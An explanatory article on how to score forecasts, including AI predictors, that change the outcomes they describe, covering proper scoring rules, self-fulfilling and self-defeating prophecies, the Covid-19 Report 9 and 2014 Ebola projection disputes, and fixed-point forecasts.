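# Evaluating AI forecasts that change the outcomes they describe

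## What does it mean for a forecast to change its own outcome, and why does that upset ordinary scoring?

A performative forecast influences the outcome it describes. Forecasts about human affairs often do this because people read them and change their plans, whereas most weather forecasts have no effect on the weather. A traffic warning can prevent a jam by sending drivers onto other roads, and a forecast of rising infections can prompt restrictions that hold infections down. Sociologists, economists and philosophers have written about the effect since at least the 1940s. It matters for artificial intelligence because people now act on AI forecasts, and forecasters are normally judged by comparing their forecasts with what happened.

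Suppose an AI predictor (any AI system whose output is a probability or a range for a future event) gives a 70% chance that a city's hospital will run out of beds next month. In response, the city postpones routine operations and opens a temporary ward, and the hospital does not run out of beds. Standard scoring gives the 70% forecast a poor score, worse than a 50% forecast would have earned. The score is the same whether the forecast was too high and the city wasted its money, or 70% was exactly the risk before the city acted and its measures removed the danger.

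### How a forecast normally gets its score

A single probability forecast is hard to call right or wrong, because an event with a 70% chance should fail to happen three times in ten. One remedy is to check the calibration of many forecasts together, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match observed frequencies. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) reports an early check of this kind on 85 rain forecasts. It rained 7% of the time when the forecasters put the chance of rain below 20%, and only half the time when they put it at 80% or more. Rain was more frequent when they gave it a higher chance, but their probabilities were too high.

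Calibration is not enough, though. A forecaster who announces the long-run average every morning is well calibrated and no help to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, therefore proposed a score that also gives credit for telling one day from another. In its common modern form, the Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. Here is a forecaster with three questions:

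| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Will the river flood by Friday? | 90% | Yes (1) | 0.01 |
| Will the rail strike go ahead? | 60% | No (0) | 0.36 |
| Will the minister resign this month? | 20% | No (0) | 0.04 |

The average is about 0.14. Someone who answered 50% every time would have scored 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the gaps for rain and for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2. On that scale, his ten worked forecasts scored 0.19, compared with 0.42 for forecasting 30% every time, which was how often it rained.) The hospital forecast put 70% on something that didn't happen, so it scores 0.49.

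Brier worried that forecasters would start "playing the system", and he wanted a score that would influence them "in no undesirable way". Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome serves that aim. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, and lower scores are better. If the score were the unsquared gap, reporting 70% would have an expected score of 0.42 and reporting 100% would have 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by faking certainty. With the squared gap, the honest report has the best expected score, 0.21, compared with 0.30 for reporting 100% and 0.25 for reporting 50%.

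The general formula is short. If the forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p, the expected Brier score is

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first part disappears when p equals q. The second part comes from the uncertainty of the event itself, and no choice of p can reduce it, so the best report is the true belief. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, define a proper scoring rule as one for which no report has a better expected result than the forecaster's actual belief. The rule is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. The forecasting platform Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score, and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score. Two proper rules can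 rank a pair of imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data.

### The assumption of 1956

The argument for honesty holds only if q stays fixed while the forecaster considers different values of p.

Waghmare and Ziegel credit the first clear statement of properness to a 1956 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) described the problem as how to pay a weatherman so that he tells you his actual probabilities. The 1956 paper's fourth assumption was that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever pays for the forecast. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), who quote this assumption in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, point out that most later work on scoring rules also makes it.

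The assumption is harmless for weather forecasts, but it fails in the hospital case and causes two problems, the first of which concerns incentives. If q changes whenever p does, then q(1 − q) is no longer constant, and the honest report may not have the lowest expected score.

The other concerns fairness, and it arises even if every forecaster is honest. A rival predictor that gave the hospital a 10% chance of running out of beds would score 0.01, which is close to perfect, while the predictor that raised the alarm would score 0.49. But the rival's good score may be due to the alarm. If the city had heard only the 10% forecast, it would have carried on with routine operations, and the beds might well have run out.

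### Four things one number can mean

The trouble starts with a chain of causes:

forecast → action → outcome

The 70% forecast leads the city to open a ward, and the ward affects whether the beds run out. Other causes, such as the size of the wave of patients, also affect the outcome but don't depend on the forecast.

Y is the event that the beds run out, and A is the city's action. P(Y | A) is the probability of Y among the cases in which A happened, and a forecast of it is a conditional forecast. P(Y | do(A)) is the probability that Y would have if somebody stepped in and made A happen, and a forecast of it is an interventional forecast. The two can differ a great deal. Cities tend to open emergency wards when a bad wave is already on its way, so a survey might find that hospitals run out of beds more often in cities with emergency wards than in those without. Comparing cities this way,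 using P(Y | A), would make the wards look harmful. P(Y | do(A)) describes what opening a ward does, and could show that it helps. The "do" can also apply to the forecast itself, so P(Y | do(F)) is the probability of Y if the predictor publishes the forecast F.

Now put some invented numbers on the hospital. With no response, the chance of running out of beds is 70%. With the extra ward it is 20%. Left to itself, the city would have a 40% chance of opening the ward anyway, on the strength of its own admissions data. A published forecast of 70% raises that to 90%. Assume for simplicity that the decision to open the ward has no link to the size of the wave, and that the forecast affects the hospital only through that decision. "The chance that the beds run out" then has four different correct values:

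| What the number may refer to | In symbols | Correct value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What will happen, if the forecast stays in a drawer | P(Y) | 50% |
| What would happen with no response | P(Y \| do(no ward)) | 70% |
| What would happen under a named action | P(Y \| do(ward)) | 20% |
| What will happen once the city has read "70%" | P(Y \| do(F = 70%)) | 25% |

The 50% is a weighted average, 0.6 × 70% plus 0.4 × 20%. The 25% uses the weights that apply after publication, 0.1 × 70% plus 0.9 × 20%.

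The predictor's 70% was exactly right as an estimate of the danger if nobody responded, but 45 points too high as a forecast of what would happen once it was published. A plain Brier score compares the forecast with what happened after publication, so it tests the second reading even if the predictor meant the first. Over many cities like this one, forecasts of 70% would have an average Brier score of about 0.39, much worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%. They would also fail a calibration check, because the beds would run out in only a quarter of the cities.

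In a city that opened the ward, nobody can check the no-response reading directly, because the month without a ward is an unrealised branch, a course of events that never happened. Switching to the published reading and announcing 25% doesn't solve the problem. The city might not have acted on so low a forecast, and then the chance would not have been 25% either. Whether there is a number that would stay true after publication (a fixed-point forecast) depends on how people react.

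Epidemiologists have terms for part of this distinction. *Scenario design for infectious disease projections* separates forecasts, which are unconditional statements of what is expected to happen, from scenario projections, which describe what would happen if certain conditions were met. By these definitions, the no-response and named-action rows of the table are projections, and the other two are forecasts. A projection doesn't normally include the probability that its conditions will be met, so a reader who mistakes it for a forecast is assuming a probability without noticing.

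The vocabulary isn't uniform. In the workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, the modeller Marc Baguelin explains that for advisers to the British government, a projection extends the current situation with conditions held constant, while a scenario assumes that conditions change. The wider meaning of "projection", which covers both, is more useful for scoring, because in both cases the first step is to check whether the assumption came true.

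### Self-defeating and self-fulfilling forecasts

The hospital forecast was self-defeating because it set off a reaction that made it less accurate, whereas a self-fulfilling forecast sets off one that makes it more accurate.

The second term goes back to the sociologist Robert Merton, whose *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) describes an invented bank that was sound in 1932 until a rumour of insolvency spread. Depositors queued to withdraw their money, the queues alarmed more depositors, and the bank failed. Merton contrasted this with Halley's comet, whose orbit does not depend on astronomers' predictions. He also noted that the person who made the prediction will "cite the actual course of events as proof" of being right. A forecaster who gave the bank a 90% chance of failing would receive an excellent Brier score of 0.01 for an event that the forecast helped to cause. Merton mentioned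 the self-defeating case only in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy".

Others have since rediscovered or renamed the self-fulfilling prophecy several times, as Biggs (2009) recounts in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. The philosopher Karl Popper called it the "Oedipus effect". Biggs adds the condition that at least some of the people involved fail to see their part in the result, as when depositors think the bank was doomed all along. Self-defeating forecasts don't require this misunderstanding. The hospital forecast will score just as badly even if the city knows that it saved the hospital.

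Philosophers of science studied this subject as "reflexive prediction", and for a while they limited it to predictions that publication turns from true to false or from false to true. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, showed why that is too narrow. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin, so Smith's chance of winning is above 99.9%. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had planned to stay at home vote for Jones. Now Jones's chance is above 99.9%. The broadcast reversed the odds but didn't guarantee the result, since the coins could still give Smith the win. Kopec instead counts any prediction whose publication changes the probability of the event. This is the useful definition for scoring probability forecasts, and it makes performativity a matter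 of degree.

Kopec also examined how much a correct prediction supports the theory behind it. If publishing the prediction was enough to cause the event, its success is no evidence for the theory, because the same prediction from a bad theory would also have come true. If publication only partly influenced the event, the effect on the evidence varies. In a toy election with three voters, the predicted result is three times as likely if the analyst's hypothesis is true as if it is false, provided nobody hears the prediction. If the prediction is announced, that ratio can drop to 2, rise to 4, or fall to 3/4, depending on who changes their vote. At 3/4, a correct prediction is evidence against the hypothesis. The same problems arise in reverse for self-defeating predictions, so the hospital's quiet month is weak evidence against the model that raised the alarm.

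All of this relies on comparing the outcome with what would have happened if nobody had published the forecast. Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, objects that scientists can't observe that world, and proposes comparing the periods before and after people take notice of the predictions instead. In the standard illustration, from the philosopher Roger Buck, an economist forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price, but growers believe the forecast and plant something else, so the glut never comes. If the economist's theory predicted prices well before growers took notice and badly afterwards, and their belief in the prediction explains the change, Harel calls the theory self-defeating with respect to those growers. The parallel for AI would be a model that predicts well while nobody sees its output and badly once people start to use it. An evaluator can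 check for this pattern, but it is suggestive at best, since other things may also change between the two periods.

### Which AI systems this concerns

Three kinds of AI predictor run into the problem, each with its own audience.

Language models can forecast events such as elections, price changes and wars by giving probabilities, which researchers commonly grade with the Brier or logarithmic score. In *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, a survey of these systems, Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) warn that published forecasts can influence outcomes in areas such as markets, though existing evaluations haven't yet established that they do.

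Clinical risk models estimate a patient's chance of an outcome such as death or deterioration within some period. Hospitals usually install these models so that staff will treat the patients they flag. If the treatment works, the high-risk score looks like a false alarm.

Epidemic models project cases, admissions or deaths for a whole population. Many are sets of equations with little that anyone would call AI, but some now use machine learning. *Weighted ensemble learning outperforms statistical, machine-learning, and deep-learning models for varicella forecasting*, for example, compares twelve models on chickenpox records from the Chinese city of Nanjing. The scoring problem is the same for every type of model, and it is most public in epidemic forecasting because the audience includes governments that can close schools and people who decide whether to stay at home. *A note on the effects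 of epidemic forecasts on epidemic dynamics* observes that people are generally not used to seeing a forecast as linked to their own response to it, and that Covid-19 blurred the line between forecasts and projections.

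## Were the pandemic projections wrong if they led governments to act?

The best-known dispute over this question concerns *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), which Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. *Report 9* estimated how many people Covid-19 would kill in Great Britain and the United States under several responses. With no response at all, it estimated 510,000 deaths in Britain. The country went into lockdown a week later, and by late 2021 the United Kingdom had recorded about 144,000 deaths. Critics call the 510,000 figure a failed forecast, while defenders answer that it didn't come true because people acted on it.

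### What Report 9 projected

The Imperial model simulates individual people, who meet others at home, at school or work, and in the wider community, and sometimes infect them. Its two most important assumptions are that each infected person would initially infect 2.4 others on average (the team also tried values from 2.0 to 2.6) and that 0.9% of infected people would die (with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4%). If nobody changed their behaviour, 81% of the population would catch the virus. If 0.9% of them died, a population of about 65 million would have a little under half a million deaths, so the famous death projection follows almost directly from the assumptions.

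| Scenario | Assumption | Deaths in Britain | Deaths in the US |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No response | No control measures, and no spontaneous change in behaviour | 510,000 | 2.2 million |
| Best mitigation | About three months of isolating cases, quarantining their households and distancing the over-70s | About 250,000 | 1.1–1.2 million |
| Suppression | Distancing for everyone, switched on and off over two years as intensive-care cases rise and fall, plus other measures | 8,700–98,000 | No total given |

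Every number in the table is a projection that holds only if its assumption does. Ferguson and colleagues did not expect 510,000 deaths. They called the first assumption "unlikely" in the sentence that introduced it, and wrote elsewhere that people would very probably change their behaviour without any government order. The 510,000 figure doesn't appear in the paper's opening summary. But their wording invited confusion, because they wrote that they "would predict" 510,000 deaths in an unmitigated epidemic and used the same verb for the other scenarios.

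The policy argument depended mainly on the middle row. Even the best mitigation would have needed at least eight times as many intensive-care beds as the two countries could provide, so the team concluded that suppression was "the only viable strategy at the current time". *Revisiting the initial COVID-19 pandemic projections* (Biggs and Littlejohn, 2021) describes the no-response figures as foundational to decisions on physical distancing. But the British government's modelling committee had already warned on 2 March of more than 500,000 deaths, according to The Business Standard's *Johnson listened to his scientists but was slow to sound the alarm*, and many other countries had imposed strict measures before Report 9 came out. The report may have brought the British lockdown forward, but the dates alone can't show by how much.

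People soon began to quote the projections without their conditions. Within ten days, a news article announced that the epidemiologist behind the model had "drastically" revised it. Truth or Fiction (2020), a fact-checking site, noted that Imperial's report of 26 March had reinforced the original projections. The supposed revision came from comparing a projection that assumed no measures against the virus with one that assumed some. A later blog post by Marks in *COVID-19 Milestone Series* compares 769,769 recorded deaths in the US and 144,433 in the UK with projections of 2.35 million and nearly 600,000, and suggests that the projections were inflated. Those projections are higher than the ones in Report 9, and the comparison treats them as forecasts of what would happen regardless of what anyone did.

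Vikram Patel of Harvard instead objected that none of the early models explicitly acknowledged their huge assumptions. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* quotes him and replies that the good models did try to be explicit, and this is true of Report 9.

Dropping the condition can also make a projection look more accurate than it was. *A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* notes that the US toll later passed one million. That is close to Report 9's mitigation figure, but mostly by coincidence. The mitigation scenario assumed a single wave, about three months of measures and no vaccine, whereas the US had several waves, longer restrictions in many states, and vaccines from the end of 2020.

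### The Ebola estimate of 2014

A similar argument had followed an earlier epidemic. In September 2014, as Ebola spread quickly in Liberia and Sierra Leone, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) built a spreadsheet model to forecast its course. *Estimating the Future Number of Cases in the Ebola Epidemic* (Meltzer, Atkins and colleagues, 2014) projected about 550,000 cases in the two countries by 20 January 2015 without additional interventions or changes in community behaviour. The researchers suspected that official counts caught only two cases in five, so they also multiplied the projection by 2.5, which gave 1.4 million.

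Meltzer and colleagues also published a projection with intervention. If about 70% of patients were in treatment units, or in other settings that reduced the risk of infecting people, by late December, the epidemic would be almost over by 20 January. In one scenario, starting the intervention 30 days later roughly tripled the peak, from 1,335 new cases a day to 4,178. Because governments had already promised help, the researchers added that their higher projections would become "very unlikely" as the measures took effect.

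The headline of Sheridan's (2014) news agency report, *US warns Ebola could infect 1.4 million by 2015*, omitted the words "worst-case scenario", which appeared in the opening sentence. CDC officials were open about wanting a reaction. According to Live Science's *Ebola Epidemic*, CDC director Tom Frieden told reporters that a surge in effort could "break the back of the epidemic". Medical News Today quoted the CDC calling its estimates "a warning and a call to action".

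The World Health Organization's final tally for the two countries was about 25,000 reported cases. The fair comparison is with 550,000, since the 1.4 million includes unreported cases. Read as a plain forecast, it was still about 22 times too high. The following January, CDC's *Questions and Answers* (2015) explained that the earlier estimates had looked at what could happen "if nothing were done", and that people had since built treatment units, handed out home-care kits and run education programmes. (Strictly, the September projection assumed that existing efforts would continue and nobody would add to them.)

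This defence has merit, but the response does not excuse one weakness in the projection. The model's estimates were within 10% of the reported cases over the first two weeks, but the January figure extrapolated almost five months beyond the last data. Meltzer and colleagues themselves suggested that three months might be a more appropriate limit. Small differences in growth rate produce large differences in case numbers over such a period. Starting from 8,000 cases at the end of September, doubling every 20 days gives about 390,000 by 20 January, while doubling every 30 days gives about 106,000. The published figure is higher than either because cases in Liberia were doubling faster. Growth might have slowed somewhat even without the CDC's warning, for example if families who had seen the disease changed how they buried their dead.

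*Modeling the impact of interventions on an epidemic of Ebola* concluded that better contact tracing and infection control would help a good deal but would not be enough to halt the epidemic. This rival model's error is harder to excuse because the projection already included a response. Its defenders would have to show that the real response went well beyond the modelled one.

### Which misses can the response explain?

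In *Forecasting for COVID-19 has failed*, Ioannidis, Cripps and Tanner (2020) make the fullest case against the Covid-19 modellers. They compared a series of projections with what happened, and rejected in advance the defence that government action explained the difference. The "worst nightmare", they wrote, would be for scientists and journals to insist that prolonged draconian measures caused the massive gap between predictions and outcomes. A lockdown combines dozens of measures, some of which may help and some of which may do harm, and they thought that crediting them all together would hide how little anyone knew.

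The examples given by Ioannidis and colleagues vary a lot in strength. In New York, scientists advising Governor Andrew Cuomo had warned that the state might need up to 140,000 hospital beds. By 10 April it had 18,569 Covid-19 patients in hospital. New Yorkers were under orders to stay at home by then, so the response could explain some of the difference, but we can't tell how much from these two numbers. Ioannidis and colleagues also point out that hospitals, expecting a surge of patients, sent thousands of infected people to nursing homes, which may have greatly increased deaths there. If so, acting on the warning caused some deaths as well as preventing others, and defenders of the projections can't assume that every reaction to them lowered the death toll.

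Projections for reopening look like a better test, because states did reopen. Ioannidis and colleagues report that Georgia had 896 deaths in the month after it began to reopen, when a model from Massachusetts General Hospital had projected more than 23,000. But a one-month count may be the wrong comparison, because the hospital's announcement, as they quote it, gave a month for lifting the restrictions and no date for the deaths: "lifting restrictions gradually over the next month can result in over 23,000 deaths". The Penn Wharton Budget Model failed more clearly. It projected 350,000 total US deaths by the end of June 2020 if states reopened, and Ioannidis and colleagues give the actual number as 122,700 in the final version of their paper. States reopened to different degrees and many people stayed cautious, but the model was supposed to describe what reopening would do, including how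 cautious people would be.

The strongest evidence that some errors were not caused by reactions to the forecasts comes from very short-range predictions. Ioannidis and colleagues checked four models that predicted each US state's deaths for the following day. In most states, the predictions came within 10% of the recorded number less than a fifth of the time, and only one model's uncertainty ranges were close to wide enough. People who die of the virus usually caught it weeks earlier, so a lockdown or any other reaction to a next-day forecast could not have caused these errors. Delays in reporting deaths probably account for some of them.

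Later evaluations of short-term forecasts found similar weaknesses. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* covers about 9.7 million forecasts of weekly cases, made one to four weeks ahead. While the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves were growing, the ranges meant to contain the true number 95% of the time did so less than half the time. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* reports that around two-thirds of the models did worse than assuming that cases would stay the same. Forecasts are supposed to allow for whatever people will do, so changes in behavior are less of an excuse for their errors than for those of a projection that assumes no response.

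The government response also can't explain an error in the fatality rate, except at the margins, for instance by keeping hospitals from overflowing. If the true rate had been half of Report 9's 0.9%, the correct projection for no response would have been about 255,000 deaths, whether or not a lockdown followed. Ioannidis and colleagues argue that the early data inflated such rates. Researchers can check the rate separately by comparing deaths with the number of infections estimated from antibody surveys. The policy advice depended less on the fatality rate than the projected death toll did. Ferguson and colleagues found that the relative effectiveness of different policies changed little for rates between 0.25% and 1%.

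Some forecasts were too low. In April 2020, Ioannidis estimated that Covid-19 would kill fewer than 40,000 Americans that season, and he analyzed the error in the same paper under the title "a fool's confession". Measures that reduce deaths can't excuse a forecast that was too low, since they should have brought the toll closer to it. Salmaso (2023), in *Insights in public health policy*, recalls that an early estimate of 100,000 US deaths seemed alarmist at first, but it was less than a tenth of the eventual toll.

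### Does one outcome say much when losses are extreme?

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on risk, attacked both the forecasters and their critics. According to the International Institute of Forecasters' *Learning from the positions of Nassim N. Taleb and John P. Ioannidis* (2020), Ioannidis considered forecasts necessary but unreliable, while Taleb objected to basing decisions on single-valued forecasts of this kind at all.

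Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, start from the fat-tailed distribution of pandemic deaths, in which a few enormous events account for most of the total. An analysis of 72 historical epidemics by two of them suggested a tail so heavy that the average death toll is infinite, in which case the average of past epidemics would not converge as more were added. In one of their illustrations, which has a milder tail and a finite average, 85% of outcomes fall below the true average and half fall below 13% of it, so a forecaster who predicted the exact average every time would look alarmist in 85 cases out of 100.

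They trace part of the problem to exponential growth. If deaths grow as

X = X₀eʳᵗ,

where r is the growth rate and t is time, then a small error in r produces a huge error in X, and errors upwards cost more than errors downwards save. The Ebola doubling times are an example.

Ioannidis and colleagues reply that serious modellers report a range of outcomes with probabilities, and that one can state the probability of an outcome falling within a given range even when the average is infinite. They also object that the 72 epidemics include only those historians noticed, which leaves out countless small outbreaks. Taleb and colleagues answer that they meant to study only large events, and that their estimate changes little when they drop many of the epidemics.

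The point about probabilities seems right for scoring. "Will deaths exceed 500,000?" is a yes-or-no question, and Taleb and colleagues accept that the Brier score suits such questions. They object that the answers are of little use for managing risk, because they don't show how far deaths might exceed 500,000.

Their argument is a good reason not to condemn a forecaster over one pandemic, but it doesn't vindicate any forecaster, since by their account forecasters "would have been wrong anyway, even if they had got their predictions right". The argument also applies less to Report 9 than to a forecast of the next unknown pandemic. By March 2020 researchers had rough measurements of this virus, and Britain's population limited the number of possible deaths. Scaling the 510,000 deaths by the plausible range of fatality rates gives roughly 230,000 to 790,000, which is a wide range but far from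 an infinite tail.

Taleb and colleagues also argue, without relying on fat tails, that nobody can judge a forecast by its later accuracy if it leads people to respond. Their example is a June 2020 warning by Anthony Fauci, the US government's leading infectious-disease scientist, that infections could reach 100,000 a day. They read it as a signal of what inaction could bring and say nobody should score it as a forecast. The US passed 100,000 recorded cases a day that November. It is hard to see why that should count in the warning's favor if staying below 100,000 would not have counted against it.

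### What "it was averted" has to show

The defenders' argument is that the projections did their job. *Mathematical Models for COVID-19 Pandemic* makes it in general terms: predictions, behaviour and epidemics develop together, so a dire prediction can change behaviour enough to bring the numbers down. This is plausible, but it only establishes that a response could explain the gap. To see what else the defence needs, suppose that the response as a whole, including vaccines, cut deaths by a fraction e. Then

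recorded deaths = deaths without a response × (1 − e).

Only the actual death toll is known, and for the UK it was about 144,000 by late 2021. Any estimate of the toll without a response can fit that figure if one assumes the response had a matching effect.

| Deaths projected without a response | Reduction needed to reach 144,000 |
| --- | --- |
| 160,000 | 10% |
| 510,000 | 72% |
| 5.1 million | 97% |

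A modeller who had projected 5.1 million deaths could use the same defence and claim to have helped save far more lives than Ferguson's team. If the defence required only that a warning was followed by government action and fewer deaths than projected, it would excuse any alarming projection, and the most exaggerated ones would appear to have saved the most lives.

So defending the projection requires an estimate of e that doesn't come from the projection itself. Ioannidis and colleagues, who criticise the projections, cite evidence from American cities in the 1918 influenza pandemic that such measures cut total deaths by only 10% to 20%. Applied to the British toll, that would imply 160,000 to 180,000 deaths without a response, and Report 9's projection would have been about three times too high. But they describe the 1918 data as questionable themselves, and Report 9 notes that infections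 rebounded in those cities once controls ended. The 1918 figure is probably too low for 2020 and 2021, when measures could hold infections down until people had been vaccinated. In 1918 no vaccine was coming, so measures mostly delayed infections.

Some defenders of the projections make the opposite mistake, assuming that the model was right. Studies that measure the benefit of lockdowns by subtracting recorded deaths from a model's no-lockdown deaths are circular if that model is the one in dispute. Evidence from outside the model, such as a comparison with Sweden's looser measures, is more useful, though it also has difficulties.

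Report 9's "no response" figure of 510,000 deaths assumed neither government measures nor voluntary caution. Even if the government had done nothing, many people would have stayed at home once the hospitals filled. The figure could therefore be a fair estimate for a population that carries on as normal and still be far too high for a country without a lockdown. The whole difference between 510,000 and 144,000 shouldn't be credited to the government, because voluntary caution would have prevented some of those deaths anyway.

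The projection could have been accurate whatever prompted the government to respond, but it saved lives only if it changed that response. News from Italy and the government committee's warning of 2 March might have led to much the same lockdown without Report 9. The report could then have been right about the danger and still have prevented very few deaths.

### Could anything have refuted the 510,000?

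Quinn, Connolly and colleagues (2025) raise the last objection in *What Lessons can Be Learned From the Management of the COVID-19 Pandemic?*, an opinion piece by critics of pandemic policy. They argue that modellers typically projected what would happen without a policy and did not try to model what would happen with it. Once governments adopted the policy, nobody could test the projection, which made it "non-falsifiable". Policymakers couldn't tell how realistic the warnings had been, and modellers got no feedback that might have led them to correct their models.

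Report 9, by Ferguson and colleagues, projected two-year British death totals under three suppression policies, with several triggers for switching distancing on and off and four assumptions about how infectious the virus was. The totals ranged from 5,600 to 120,000. The UK had recorded 144,000 deaths before the two years were up, so Report 9 was too low on the scenario closest to what happened. The comparison is rough because the government didn't follow the paper's triggers, and more infectious variants and vaccines both arrived during the period. But the fact that people responded doesn't excuse the error, because the scenario already included a response. The result also counts against the idea that the model exaggerated everything.

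Researchers at Edinburgh University re-ran the published code for Imperial College London's projections, and Imperial's *BMJ study confirms Imperial COVID-19 projections* presents the result as confirmation that the work was "robust, reproducible and sound". Re-running the code can show that the calculations are sound and that the projections with measures were reasonable, but not how many people would have died without measures.

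Quinn and colleagues also weaken their own charge that the projections were unfalsifiable. They cite cases where governments declined the recommended measures, including Sweden in 2020 and England's Omicron wave, and argue that the models then proved badly wrong. If those cases were fair tests, the projections could be falsified.

The charge is right about the top row of the table, because nobody will ever observe Britain in 2020 with no response. But the inputs can be tested, and they rule out the more extreme numbers. A toll of 5.1 million with 81% of the population infected would mean that almost one infected person in ten died, and early data on infections and deaths would soon have shown that to be wrong. The same checks can't distinguish 510,000 from, say, 350,000, because the difference depends on how many people would have stayed at home without being told to.

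Within that margin, little stops alarming projections from becoming more extreme. Ioannidis and colleagues suspect that extreme forecasts are more likely to be published. They also suggest that epidemic forecasting kept thriving despite its failures because, before Covid-19, even vast errors seldom did society serious harm. British modelling of the 2009 swine flu pandemic gave a range of 3,100 to 65,000 deaths, and 457 people died.

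## Can a forecast be correct if people react to it?

A forecast, unlike the projections in the pandemic disputes, has to account for what people do after reading it. Whether any number can be correct once people have read it depends largely on how sharply they react.

Boeken and colleagues call a published forecast F correct if

F = P(Y | do(F)).

A forecast can be correct even if people react to it, as long as the probability after they react equals the one forecast. Such a forecast is called a fixed point. The 70% hospital forecast was not a fixed point, because publishing it cut the risk to 25%.

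Suppose a government locks down whenever the forecast chance of a large epidemic wave is above 50%, and a lockdown always prevents the wave. At 50% or below, the government does nothing and the wave always comes. A forecast of 80% is wrong because there will be no wave, and a forecast of 30% is wrong because the wave is certain. Every other forecast is wrong for one of these two reasons, even if the forecaster knows exactly how the virus and the government behave. The best possible Brier score is 0.25, from announcing 50%, and someone who knew nothing about the virus or the government could get the same score by announcing 50% too.

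Now suppose the reaction is gradual, and each extra point on the forecast makes people slightly more careful:

P(wave) = 0.9 − 0.5F

| Published forecast | Chance of a wave afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 90% |
| 30% | 75% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 90% | 45% |

Suppose a country faces a 90% risk if no one responds, but announcing a forecast of 60% prompts a response that lowers the risk to 60%. The forecast is then correct, and a forecaster who announced it in many similar countries would pass a calibration check.

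The hospital example also has a fixed point if the city's reaction varies smoothly with the forecast. Suppose the chance of opening the extra ward rises in a straight line from 40% after a forecast of zero to 90% after a forecast of 70%. Then a forecast of about 37% is correct.

### Why a gradual reaction is enough

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts necessarily invalidate themselves. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) describes how two papers from 1954 answered him. In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani studied prices. They separated private predictions, which stay secret and change nothing, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could still come true. Herbert Simon studied elections, where a poll can help the leader (a bandwagon effect) or the candidate who is behind (an underdog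 effect).

They answered that some forecast will be correct whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that it has no sudden jumps. The reaction can be drawn as a curve across a square, with the published forecast along the bottom, from 0% to 100%, and the resulting probability up the side. A forecast is correct where the curve meets the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, because the two probabilities are equal there. The curve starts on or above the diagonal, because no probability is below 0%, and ends on or below it, because none is above 100%. A curve without jumps must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. The lockdown rule has no correct forecast because its curve jumps over the diagonal, from 100% to 0%, just past the 50% mark. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a result in topology, extends the argument to forecasts of several quantities at once.

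The proof establishes that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster still has to find it. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this requires knowing the whole reaction, including how far people will believe the forecast. In the gradual example, if people reacted only half as strongly, the correct forecast would be 72%. A forecaster who overestimated the public's trust and announced 60% would then see waves 75% of the time. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the major difficulties lie in making the private prediction. That looks optimistic, because only a public prediction requires an estimate of the forecaster's own credibility.

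Critics have also attacked the assumption of continuity. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports the view that real social reactions are rarely so smooth, so the theorem rarely applies. The cosmologist John Barrow wrote in a 1998 letter to a newspaper that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices".

This objection is strong against a yes-or-no prediction but weaker against a probability. If people have different cut-offs, the share who stay at home rises fairly smoothly with the forecast, even if each person makes a yes-or-no choice. Uncertainty about a single decision-maker can have the same effect. If the forecaster knows only that the government's cut-off is equally likely to be anywhere between 40% and 60%, then 50% is a correct forecast given that knowledge. A 50% forecast would be well calibrated across many governments with different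 cut-offs, but for one government with a fixed cut-off it would miss in the same direction every time.

Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to markets under uncertainty and found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it uses only a very narrow class of data.

### When several forecasts would be correct

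Some reactions have more than one fixed point. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that publishes an AI's estimate of the chance of a bank run. Readers use the estimate to decide whether to withdraw their money. Under the paper's formula for how readers react, an estimate of 10%, 60% or 90% would be correct once published.

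| Forecast of a bank run | Chance after publication | Expected Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |

The 10% and 90% forecasts are equally accurate and well calibrated, but publishing the first probably leaves the bank safe, while publishing the second probably ruins it. Since accuracy scores can't decide between them, the choice has to depend on which outcome people want. Oesterheld and colleagues treat fixed points as the standard of honesty because readers can rely on a number that stays true after publication, but they would also want a powerful AI predictor to choose good fixed points over bad ones.

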